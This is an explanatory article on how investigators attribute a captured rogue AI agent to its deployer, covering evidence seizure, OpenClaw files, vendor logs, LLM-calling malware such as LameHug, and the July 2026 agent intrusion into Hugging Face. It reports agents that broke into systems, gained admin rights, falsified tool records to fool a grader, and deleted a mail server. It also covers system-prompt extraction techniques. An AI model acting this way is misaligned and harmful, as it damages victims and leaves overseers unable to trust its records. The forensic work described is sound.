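# Interrogating a captured rogue AI agent to identify who deployed it

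## What it means to capture an agent, and what could name its deployer

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, reads the result and chooses again. People use agents to write code, answer customers and run errands online. Some use them for fraud, harassment and hacking, and occasionally an agent does harm that nobody asked for. The victims see the messages, the network traffic or the damaged server, but rarely the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its task.

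Suppose an investigator gets hold of such an agent. It answers messages, or it sits on a machine the police have seized, and nobody knows whose it is. The investigator can question it, read its files, test its model and compare its activity with records that others keep. The aim is attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for the agent. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, define the task as working out who deployed an agent from an observed interaction, and they believe nobody had treated it as a separate security problem before. They grant that human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons, but they think agents make the difficulty more pressing because one deployer can run many of them at machine speed, and because deployers don't intend some of the harm.

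Unless an agent is captured, outsiders have only the traces it leaves in public. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining such traces. They started from reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations, so they had the deployer's name from the beginning. They inferred that the agents had probably been assigned research into public health and other data, possibly as part of an evaluation. Some of the agents' tactics had erased records or put them out of reach, so the team could not rule out access to sensitive data.

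### The parts of an agent and who controls them

The core of an agent is its model, a very large set of numbers (weights) fixed by training. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains the model. A vendor hosts it, answers the calls that agents send to it, and keeps the customer account behind those calls. The developer and vendor are often the same company, but inference providers such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve openly released models that others trained. A deployer with enough hardware can also download an open model and run it without a vendor.

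The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the agent's tools, stores its memory and passes text to and from the model. Much of the literature calls it scaffolding. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how it combines the system prompt, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned into a single input for the model. The system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions, which come before everything else the model reads. Memory files carry notes from one session to the next, since the weights do not normally change while the agent works. The tools may include a browser, a command line or a bank account. Credentials (passwords, keys, tokens) give access to both the tools and the vendor's service.

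On a real machine, most of these parts are plain files. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, and found nearly all of its data in one hidden folder. One file contains the choice of model and the permissions, and another contains the keys to the vendor's service. Text files such as SOUL.md describe the agent's persona. USER.md records what the agent has learned about its user, such as time zone and current projects. The folder also holds transcripts of what the agent read, wrote and did in each session.

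The deployer controls the agent's objectives, system prompt, tools, loop and infrastructure. If the machine is rented, a hosting company also has a customer record for it. The vendor controls the model but sees only the text that enters or leaves its own systems, so it does not observe what the agent does in the outside world.

But whoever controls part of an agent may not have written it. Strangers write many of the add-on skills that agents load, and the agent itself writes much of its memory. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that harm can emerge from long sequences of steps, stored memory and third-party skills that no single party controlled from end to end. An investigator who finds a name on the machine should therefore consider where it was stored. A name in a configuration file was typed or installed by someone, whereas the model may have written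 a name in a memory note based on what a passing correspondent told it.

The deployer may not be the person who requested the harmful action. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) in which an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. They ask whether the blame lies with the people who built the framework and gave it unrestricted command-line access, or with the company whose training made the model so compliant. Identifying the deployer shows who set the agent running, but doesn't settle who is at fault.

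### Four degrees of capture

Capturing an agent can mean anything from reaching it through a chat window to having a vendor's full cooperation, and what an investigator can learn depends heavily on the kind of access they have.

| Degree of capture | What the investigator has | What it allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact only | A channel that the agent answers, such as chat, e-mail or telephone | Asking questions; sending test prompts that may identify the model; placing distinctive text where the agent will read it | The system prompt, files and account, except where the agent repeats their contents |
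| Seized machine, model at a vendor | Harness, system prompt, memory, transcripts, credentials | Reading the files directly; finding the vendor and the account key; questioning the agent for as long as the vendor answers its calls | The weights, the vendor's own logs, any reasoning that the vendor withholds |
| Weights in hand | The model itself, on hardware under the investigator's control | Unlimited questioning; examining internal activity; comparing the model with known ones | A vendor account (there may be none); the deployer's files, unless they came with the weights |
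| Cooperating vendor | Logs tied to accounts, and the exact model version | Matching the agent's activity to a session and an account; rerunning the session | Events outside the model calls; the human being behind the account |

An investigator may have two of these at once, and deeper access to the model does not always help identify the deployer.

Contact gives the investigator what the auditing literature calls black-box access, which means they can only send text and read replies. Whether they can make contact depends on how the agent behaves. Chocron and colleagues distinguish agents that accept inbound contact, such as through a support line, from agents that start their own conversations and that an investigator can reach only by guessing where they will go next. A hostile deployer can also put a filter between the outside world and the model to rewrite or drop incoming text. The investigator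 is then questioning the model and the filter together, and a strange answer may come from the filter.

An investigator who seizes the machine can read the system prompt and the keys directly, and no longer has to rely on the agent's word for much of what matters. But Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not save the complete input for each model call. It also doesn't always have the model's full reasoning, because the vendors of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted fragments instead. Restarting the agent does not recover the missing data. When the two researchers repeated identical actions under fixed conditions, they got different traces. A request for a reminder, for example, sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a text file. If the vendor has already suspended the account, the harness has no model to call, and an investigator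 who connects a different model is talking to a different agent with the same files.

An examiner who holds the weights has white-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this lets the examiner study the model's internal activity, train it further, and mount stronger attacks than text alone permits. Although this is the deepest access to a model, it may help least in finding the deployer. If the weights match an open release, anyone could have downloaded them. They are distinctive only if the deployer, or someone before the deployer, changed them. And if the deployer self-hosts the model, no vendor has a log of its calls, which is why Chocron and colleagues leave such agents out of their method.

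A vendor that opens its records can supply a log that none of the other degrees of capture provides. In the system that Chocron and colleagues describe, this log holds the input and output of every call, with the time, session and account. But Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. An investigator who takes two months to identify the vendor may therefore find that it no longer has the session.

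Rerunning a session requires still more: the complete inputs, the same model version, the runtime settings, the harness code and the state of the tools at the time. The deployer has half of these, so a rerun works best when the investigator has both the machine and the vendor's help.

### From the model to a person

To identify the deployer, an investigator has to trace the model to the vendor that hosted it, then to a customer account, and then to the person or organisation behind that account. Each step needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one step often doesn't help with the next.

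A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or replies that lets an examiner recognise that model or one derived from it. It bears only on the first link and narrows the field very little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Proving that an agent runs on Claude therefore excludes only the customers of other models.

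Identifying the model does not identify the vendor either, since several companies may serve the same open model. The configuration on a seized machine usually identifies the vendor, and OpenClaw's transcripts also record any change of model during a session. The deployer of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published a defamatory article about a software developer, rotated between several models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. An investigator may therefore have to follow several chains at once.

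Once the vendor is known, identifying the account requires audit logs, which are records of the agent's actions kept by the harness, the vendor or a service the agent used. The victim's log records the harmful actions but doesn't identify the account, which appears in the vendor's log without any record of the harm. Chocron and colleagues propose linking the two logs by showing the agent distinctive content and having the vendor search its logs for that content.

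The last link has the weakest technical evidence. A key may belong to a company where fifty people use it, or to someone who lost it. Agents also pick up credentials while operating, so a key found on an agent can lead to one of its victims rather than the deployer. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 used some credentials that the platform's users had left exposed on the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report.

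An investigator who is 90 per cent sure of each of the three links, given the ones before it, is only about 73 per cent sure of the whole chain. An agent identifier would shorten the chain. The agent would present this credential, which ties it to a registered deployer much as a number plate ties a car to its keeper. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues indexed do not even disclose by default that they are AI. The American standards body NIST named agent identity as a priority in February 2026, and Shapira and colleagues leave open whether current agent designs can support such a standard.

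### What an agent is able to report

An agent can report only what is in its weights, its context (the text in front of the model at that moment), and the files it can open, or what it can look up with its tools. If the deployer's name is in none of these places, no questioning technique will reveal it. The model may still produce a name, because it can generate plausible text without having the information.

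The model's weights usually don't help identify the deployer. If the deployer only rents the model, its training ended before this deployment began, so the weights can reveal the developer's name and a lot of general knowledge but nothing about the deployer. The exception is a deployer who trained the model further on their own material.

The context is more promising, since it contains the system prompt and the task. But an agent can send e-mails or scan servers without knowing who it is working for. In long sessions, the harness also replaces older text with a summary, so earlier details may be lost unless a transcript or memory file preserves them.

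Files and tools can make up for some of this. An agent with a command line may be able to read the user name on its machine or list nearby folders. Even without a name, a time zone, a project title and a usual working language may together point to fairly few people. How much this adds depends on the degree of capture. An investigator who has the machine can read the same files directly and has little reason to prefer the agent's account of them, but if the investigator has only a chat window, that account may be the only available evidence of what the machine contains.

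### Two meanings of "rogue"

People call agents "rogue" in two senses, and the difference matters for attribution. In the first sense, the agent does what a malicious deployer wants, and is rogue only to its victims. An example is a romance-scam agent that courts hundreds of people. In the second, the agent exceeds its instructions. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent deployed to reduce customer cancellations. Guilt-laden messages work, so the agent escalates until it is harassing people.

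AI agents have already exceeded their instructions. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that models being tested at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to trick real people into inserting malware into an open-source project. People disagree about whether "rogue" is the right word for such behaviour. Haggstrom's *Going rogue* discusses an article whose headline rejected the word for the models that broke into Hugging Face.

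A malicious deployer has reason to keep their name out of the system prompt, filter what reaches the model and perhaps plant somebody else's name. If the agent has merely strayed, the account in its configuration is probably the deployer's real one, because they had no reason to hide it. They may also not know that the agent is theirs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 logged events but did not identify the model behind them, which Hugging Face did not know. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a worried customer, and it took another three days for matching credentials to suggest to OpenAI that the agents were its own. A deployer's failure to come forward is therefore weak evidence of concealment, and a sincere denial does not clear anyone.

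The investigator will often not know at first which sense applies, and a single agent can give mixed signs. Gruber and Hilgert suggest classifying each action separately by whether the user instructed it directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. Even with this scheme, hijacked agents are difficult to handle. If a browsing agent follows instructions planted on a web page and starts copying out private data, tracing the agent leads to a deployer who never wanted the harm and does not identify whoever planted the instructions.

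## Securing the agent and reading its files and logs

An investigator who gains control of a running agent is safer isolating it, copying its memory and disk, recording who has handled the copies, and saving a state from which it can run again before asking it any questions. Asking straight away who it works for is usually a mistake, because the questions enter the agent's memory and can influence its later answers. An agent that is still online may also pass the questions on to its deployer.

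This order comes from older practice with seized computers, which fits AI systems imperfectly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) adapt that practice to AI in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*. They present their workflow as a starting point because nobody has yet evaluated it across a body of real investigations.

### Isolating the agent

Switching the machine off destroys whatever exists only in memory, including the text the model was working with and any vendor key that the harness received at start-up and never wrote to a file. It may also leave an encrypted disk unreadable without the deployer's password. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, keeps its runtime logs in a temporary directory, which many Linux systems empty on restart. They also found that OpenClaw deletes log files more than 24 hours old when it starts up. Someone who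 seizes the machine on Friday and restarts the agent on Monday to question it will probably lose Friday's logs.

Leaving the agent online is risky too. OpenClaw takes instructions through chat services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, so the deployer can tell it to delete its files. It also keeps running its scheduled jobs, and each job changes the memory and transcripts that the investigator wants to copy. An agent with a messaging tool may also report the investigator's questions to the deployer, as it routinely reports other events.

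But the deployer can also notice the isolation. Someone who gets a summary from the agent every morning will notice when the summaries stop, and can then close the vendor account, wipe other servers or warn accomplices. The investigator can't keep the deployer from noticing for long, but can choose when to isolate the agent. Before doing so, the investigator should ask the vendor and the hosting company to preserve their records, especially since vendors may delete session contents within weeks.

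An agent on a rented virtual machine is the easiest to secure, and Gruber and Hilgert note that people commonly run OpenClaw this way. The hosting company can freeze the whole machine and copy its memory and disk at the same instant, so the software inside has no chance to react. On a physical computer, the investigator has to block the network, copy the memory from the running system with a tool that overwrites a little of it, and then take the disk.

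When a vendor hosts the model, cutting every connection also stops the agent from working. An investigator with the legal authority to do so could leave only the connection to the vendor open and record its traffic. Because OpenClaw doesn't keep the full input, this recording might be the only complete copy of the system prompt as the model receives it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the recording works only if it is already running when the request is sent. Setting it up also alters the machine, so it should wait until after the memory copy. The extra calls may also appear in the usage figures the vendor gives its customer.

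If the agent is attacking someone, stopping it comes first, and the investigator has to accept whatever evidence that costs.

### Copying the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds of evidence by how quickly they vanish. The memory of the processors that run the model vanishes fastest. It can change within a single request, and investigators can hardly ever recover it with current tools. The text assembled for the model, network traffic in transit, and the host machine's working memory come next. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved memory last longer, though some keep changing while the agent runs. The weights and training data are the most stable. The investigator should collect the fastest-vanishing evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more.

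Much of this ranking matters more for explaining an agent's behaviour than for finding its deployer. The vendor key and the deployer's chat account are normally in files that change slowly, so they often survive a careless shutdown. Such a shutdown is more likely to destroy evidence of what instructions the agent had and what it knew at the time. However, some useful records are short-lived even on disk. For example, OpenClaw can start helper agents for parts of a task, and its register of them may drop an entry 60 minutes after creating it.

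*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends noting the version number of any stored data the agent used. If the data has no version number or the agent could write to it, the investigator should copy it in full. Memory files almost always need a full copy for this reason.

Each copy needs a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, which lets anyone check later that the copy has not changed. The custody record lists who took the copy, when and with what tool, and everyone who has held it since. It should also state how far the machine's clock was from the true time, so that the investigator can match the machine's logs against those of a vendor or a victim. A hash proves only that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so it cannot show whether the agent or the deployer falsified the file before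 the seizure.

### Saving a copy that can run again

Questioning also starts from the frozen machine, or from an exact image of its memory and disk. Investigators question a duplicate and discard it afterwards. If a question goes badly, they can start again with a fresh duplicate that has no memory of it. They can also ask many duplicates the same question and compare the answers.

Questioning the original agent can contaminate its memory. An OpenClaw agent keeps a daily memory log, and its standard instructions are to read the two most recent logs at the start of each session. Suppose an investigator asks on Monday whether the agent works for a particular company, and the agent notes the conversation in its log. On Tuesday it reads the note and mentions the company to a second investigator, who assumes the agent knew of the connection before anyone questioned it.

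If a vendor hosts the model, saving the machine preserves only part of the agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator can preserve only the transcripts and the version label that the vendor reports. It later learns that the vendor has updated the model, so it can't tell whether the model it tests is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model, settings and stored data that produced it. No standard mechanism for this exists yet, so an investigator can ask the vendor early to keep the exact version available, and should be wary of treating a later version as the same model.

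### What seized files can show

An ordinary OpenClaw installation collects a lot of identifying material. Most of the items below come from Gruber and Hilgert's inventory of its files.

| What the investigator finds | What it can show about the deployer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and persona files | The task, and sometimes a company, product or person | The deployer may have copied a public template, and the agent may have edited the files |
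| List of chat accounts that may give the agent orders | A Telegram account, which the service can tie to a phone number | Someone may have registered it with another person's number |
| Headers of incoming Telegram messages | Display name, user name, numeric ID and time of each order | Anyone with permission to write to the agent leaves the same kind of header |
| Vendor keys | The customer account behind the model calls | The key may be stolen or shared |
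| Other logins | Servers and online services that the agent could enter | The agent may have collected them from its victims |
| Payment details | A bank or exchange that has checked a customer's identity | The card may be stolen |
| Scheduled jobs | A time zone and a daily routine | The deployer may have chosen hours that suit the targets |
| Voice notes, photographs and paired devices | A voice, a place, a particular telephone | They may belong to an employee or a relative |

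The chat accounts are probably the most valuable of these items when the deployer has been careless. A vendor key leads to whoever pays for the model, while the message headers show which account sent each order, and at what minute. The investigator still has to check who wrote each order. When an OpenClaw agent delegates a task to a helper, the helper's transcript labels the instruction as coming from the user, although the first agent wrote it. Someone who reads only that transcript could mistake the agent's own idea for the deployer's command.

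Language is weaker evidence of who the deployer is than it used to be, because a model can write a persona file in whatever language the deployer asks for. Short messages that the deployer typed in a hurry are more useful than polished instructions.

When Gruber and Hilgert repeated their runs, the agent's memory entries and choice of tools varied, but the configuration files, credential stores and folder layout were the same each time. Examiners have reason to give these ordinary files more weight because conventional software writes them predictably, although a deployer could still plant them. OpenClaw keeps backups of earlier configurations, with the time of the last change, so an examiner can see whether a name has been there for months or appeared an hour before the seizure. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript and removes it from the index. If the runtime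 logs record a tool call that is missing from the transcript, somebody may have tampered with the transcript. However, a deployer who edits a memory file by hand leaves no trace in the transcript.

A machine that runs its own model may have no vendor key, so a history of what someone typed into the model could be the best lead. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) examines Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp, three popular programs for running models locally. Their prompt histories, downloaded models, settings and logs have no standard location, and most examiners don't know where to look.

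### Malware that carries its prompts and keys

Some malware now calls a language model while it runs. The simpler programs send fixed requests and execute the commands that come back, so they hardly count as agents, but like agents they need prompts and access to a model. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* explains that such a program has to carry its prompts and a way to reach the model, usually a vendor key. Anyone who obtains the program can read both.

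LameHug, which attackers e-mailed to Ukrainian government bodies in 2025, is the best-known case. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Ukraine's computer emergency response team as saying that the program sends fixed text descriptions through Hugging Face's service to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba Cloud. The model turns them into commands that gather system information and documents from the infected computer. An examiner can therefore learn the model, the vendor and the purpose of the attack from the program, without questioning any model.

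The keys are much less informative. SentinelLABS found 284 different Hugging Face keys across the samples, all of which had already appeared in a dump of leaked credentials in 2023. The program's developers probably included so many to keep it working if any one key was blocked. An investigator who asked Hugging Face who owned the keys would get a list of people whose keys had leaked. The vendor's logs might not help much more, since the calls came from the infected computers and would lead to the victims.

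The rest of the infrastructure also belonged to other people. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* reports that the attackers sent the e-mails from a compromised account and controlled the malware through legitimate servers they had broken into. CERT-UA linked the activity with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, lists APT28 as a user of LameHug but omits the level of confidence. Language would not have identified the attackers either, because one variant had a Ukrainian file name, presumably to get a Ukrainian official to open it.

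Keys also turn up in many harmless programs. SentinelLABS searched a year of uploads to VirusTotal, a service that checks submitted files for malware, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless, and developers had probably left many of the keys in by mistake. Searching for prompts worked better, particularly once the researchers had a language model score each prompt for malicious intent.

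Their search found MalTerminal, a program that uses GPT-4 to write ransomware or code to control a computer remotely. It calls an OpenAI address that the company retired in November 2023, so the author probably wrote it before then. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it in an attack and could not tell whether the author was a criminal or a security tester. The same doubt arose with PromptLock, which the security company ESET announced as the first AI-powered ransomware before it turned out to be a university's proof of concept. Its prompts described in some detail what the program should do to a victim's files, but they did not reliably indicate who had written it or why.

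### How investigators traced the July 2026 intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was attributed without any testimony from an agent. The agents were active on the platform's systems until 13 July. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had not yet identified the model or the deployer, and could say only that the harness seemed to derive from one made for security research. It did not know whether the agents ran on a vendor's model with its safeguards bypassed or on an open model that the attacker hosted.

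The company had plenty of evidence by then. Its later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, reconstructs the attack from logs the agent left on a code sandbox, a rented environment for running programs. An outside security company, HiddenLayer, also came across two public repositories that the agent was using to store its working material. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* lists 547 files, of which its systems retrieved 510, including the agent's tools, command output and stolen data. This evidence showed in detail what the agent had done, but it did not lead Hugging Face to a deployer.

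Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other investigators to test their tools on real malicious material before they need them.

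OpenAI began investigating the same events on 19 July, when a monitoring tool alerted it to unusual activity by accounts on its internal research systems. Its staff connected the activity with a cybersecurity test that some of its models were taking. According to OpenAI's technical report, nothing at that point suggested a link with Hugging Face. While examining the test, the staff found that the agents had been storing files in an account at an outside company, which the report calls Organization 1. They preserved the files and, on 20 July, found Hugging Face credentials among them.

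OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. Hugging Face said its investigation had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of a software server that OpenAI ran. OpenAI told the public the next day.

The three matches differ in strength. Stolen credentials can pass from one thief to another, so the matching credentials alone showed only that the two companies might be looking at the same incident. The shared storage account made a coincidence much less likely, but it belonged to an Organization 1 customer whose login had leaked onto the internet. An investigator who stopped at the registered account holder would have named another victim. Only the hostname pointed directly to OpenAI, and even a hostname can come from a hijacked machine or be planted to mislead investigators.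 The case was convincing because OpenAI could find the same activity in its own internal records.

That last step depended on the deployer being willing to investigate and report what it found. A hostile deployer would have kept quiet on 20 July. Hugging Face could still have pursued the hostname and the storage account through the courts or the police, but that would have taken longer, and the records might have been gone by then.

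### Working from transcripts that agents had altered

After OpenAI came forward, it let outsiders study the agents' behaviour. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They already knew who had deployed the agents, so METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is useful here mainly for what it shows about the quality of the evidence.

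The investigators had more records than most investigations do. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. But in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents had falsified tool records, so the transcript showed one action when the agent had taken another. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials. The investigators could not rule out subtler ones, and their automated search had missed some known examples.

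How far this result carries over depends partly on the agents' motive. Judging by their written reasoning, they wanted to fool the program they thought would grade their test and seemed uninterested in deceiving human investigators. They also made little effort to change their written reasoning, so METR could compare it with the tool records. An outsider who has only the vendor's summary of that reasoning could make only a weaker comparison. Because the agents altered these records for reasons of their own, an investigator can't assume that the deployer made a false entry.

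Gaps were more common than falsifications. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of individual actions, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. The investigators also took 100 random messages from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. They could make this check because the same events were recorded in two separate places. But OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

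METR also relied on AI to read the material, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign of deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have noticed it. Hugging Face had avoided this conflict by using another developer's model, although it chose that model for other reasons.

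METR could not question the other main model, an internal research model that ran about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had locked down the weights by 23 July and stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before it agreed the terms of the outside investigation. It told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and closed it to researchers. Shutting away a model that had just broken into another company is easy to defend, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could place the model in the same situation again, change one detail and see whether it behaved differently. Since OpenAI kept the weights, it could still allow such tests in a sealed environment. An investigator who preserves an agent should arrange a way to run it safely as well as store it.

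*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues from METR's findings that evidence should be kept outside the environment agents can influence. It proposes computing codes from selected records as they arise and storing the codes in an outside system, so that any later change to those records can be detected. This would help against an agent or deployer who rewrites old logs. But it would have done little about the falsifications METR confirmed, because those entries were false from the start and the outside system would have received valid codes for them.

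For attribution, investigators should therefore prefer records that neither the agent nor the deployer controls, such as the logs of a vendor, a hosting company, a victim or some other service the agent used. The agent's transcript is still worth reading closely, but investigators should not rely on an entry that points to a deployer until they find a match in one of those outside records.

### A reconstruction from public records

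In the security company Asymmetric Security's investigation of agents that had reportedly targeted the Australian government, Majid and colleagues worked only from web archives, public reports from a website-scanning service, and a saved copy of a wiki page that an administrator had since deleted. They had no seized machine, transcripts or help from a vendor. On the wiki page, an agent had asked on 21 June for exact prescription figures from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and for advice on how to retrieve them. The team also found searches elsewhere for the same kind of figures and for trade and university statistics. From this evidence, they inferred the agents' task.

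The public records made it easier to see what was attempted than whether it worked. The team found archived requests that probed a climate-data site for files it should not have exposed, but no sign that the probes succeeded. It also found attempts to get extra records from a US Department of Education database, but could not confirm that any worked. Agents did reach a test version of the Australian institute's website and received data from it, all of it public as far as the team knows. Because records had been erased, the lack of evidence for a serious breach is only weak evidence that none occurred.

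The reconstruction is even weaker as evidence of who deployed the agents, because the team had OpenAI's name from the start. An archived request can show that someone requested a certain file from a website at a certain time, and a cluster of similar requests can show that they probably had a common source. But the archive doesn't link the requests to a vendor account, and another deployer's agents might have made similar requests if they had a similar task. Confirming that OpenAI deployed the agents would require OpenAI's own logs.

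## Asking the agent who runs it

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A forum post titled *Should OpenAI's rogue agent be punished?* (2026) then proposed interviewing and cross-examining the agent, in public or in court, to establish what it had intended, as a trial does with a human defendant. Victims would have a right to question the software that had damaged their systems, and developers would have to keep the transcripts and weights needed for this.

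One commenter asked whether a model has access to the truth about its past intentions, even if it is willing to share it. Another replied that OpenAI could restore the agent to any point in its run and ask what it was trying to do then. Restoring it is technically possible because a language model carries nothing from one step to the next except the text in its context and values computed from that text, so the same weights and text recreate its earlier state. It is less clear whether the agent could then describe its aims accurately.

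In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had hacking agents attack decoy servers, then interviewed them with their context intact, posing as their deployer. In some runs, the decoy required the agent to name its model. Judging by their messages and reasoning, no agents treated this requirement as hostile during the attack, but two of nine cited it as suspicious when asked afterwards. Nine interviews prove little, though this is what one would expect if agents construct some of their explanations only when asked.

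The agents' goals were less obvious than a third commenter thought when he or she saw no point in an interview. OpenAI's report describes agents that thought Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since they could already produce the answers. METR relied on reasoning the agents wrote at the time, which is usually better evidence of a motive than a later account.

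Interviews are more promising for recovering an agent's instructions. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had not published the prompt it gave the agents. If OpenAI unlocked the model that ran most of the agents, an agent restored to the start of its run would have that prompt in its context and might repeat it.

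Asking an agent who deployed it is mostly asking it to repeat a name from its instructions. It can do that without insight into its own motives, so the objection about past intentions is much weaker here. This applies to an ordinary agent, which nobody has trained or instructed to keep its deployer secret.

### What to ask

Asking the agent "Who gave you this task?" often fails to identify the deployer. The agent may know its deployer only as "the user" or by a display name on a chat service, and a helper agent may name the agent that started it. It's more useful to ask when and how the last instruction arrived and how it was worded. The investigator can then compare the reply with the chat service's records.

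Answers about accounts and tools are the easiest to check. If the agent lists an e-mail address, a code-hosting account and a model vendor, the investigator has three organisations to approach. Since agents also pick up other people's credentials, the investigator should ask how and when the agent got each credential. A copy of the agent running offline can describe an account but can't show that the login works.

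An investigator can also ask what the agent was told to avoid. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it disclosed all 6,973 tokens. It then persuaded its own helper agents to disclose theirs, though they had at first refused. The helper that runs commands was told not to force changes onto a project's main branch, a rule that reflects a particular working environment. Similarly, a deployer who forbids an agent to email a certain firm or touch a certain server probably has some connection with it. General prohibitions don't help identify the deployer, because 83 per cent of the prompts that Zheng and colleagues recovered ruled out illegal activity.

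Naming a company in the question can also affect the answer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an exchange in Chinese in which a user asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes, and then denied that Google had. It continued to claim this when the user switched to English. An investigator who suspects a particular company should therefore start with open questions that don't name it.

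### Questioning many copies

An investigator can ask the same question hundreds of times, each time to a fresh copy of the saved agent, which will not remember earlier questions the way a human witness would.

The replies will differ, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. Repeating the interview therefore brings out details that a single interview would miss. If a detail appears in only 2 per cent of replies, 200 duplicates have a 98 per cent chance of producing it at least once. But details that rare are often made up, so the investigator should treat them as leads to check.

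Duplicates also let the investigator test whether the questioning itself affects the answers. Half of them can be asked about accounts first, and the other half about the deployer first. If a company's name comes up only after a question that hinted at its industry, the hint probably produced it. The investigator can also suggest one company to some duplicates and a rival to others. If both groups say yes, the agent is agreeing with whatever the investigator suggests.

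An investigator learns the most by changing the agent's files. Suppose most duplicates of the agent name the same company. The investigator deletes one memory note from a fresh batch of duplicates and asks again. If the name disappears, it came from that note, and the next step is to find out who wrote it.

Questioning 200 copies of the agent does not produce 200 independent answers, because the copies share the same weights and files. If a memory file contains a false name, they may all repeat it.

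### Recovering the system prompt

Investigators have to question the model to recover its system prompt when they have only a chat window, or when the seized files don't contain the full prompt. They ask the model to repeat, summarise or translate the text that came before the conversation.

Attempts to extract an agent's system prompt often succeed. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) reports success rates of about 99 per cent for short prompts and 87 per cent for long ones on GPT-4, now an old model. It is harder to tell whether the extracted text is real, because a model can also invent a convincing system prompt.

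Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, proposed a way to tell whether a model is repeating its real prompt or inventing one. If separate attempts, each in a new session, produce the same text, the model is probably copying it from somewhere, because invented text should vary. They wrote five requests and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more, which gave up to 105 attempts at each prompt. To compare the attempts, they trained a small model on 16,000 recovered texts for which they knew the true prompt. The model estimated what share of the true prompt a recovered text contained, given the other texts from the same target. They repeated the estimate with the other texts in different orders, averaged the results, and took the text with the highest average as their guess.

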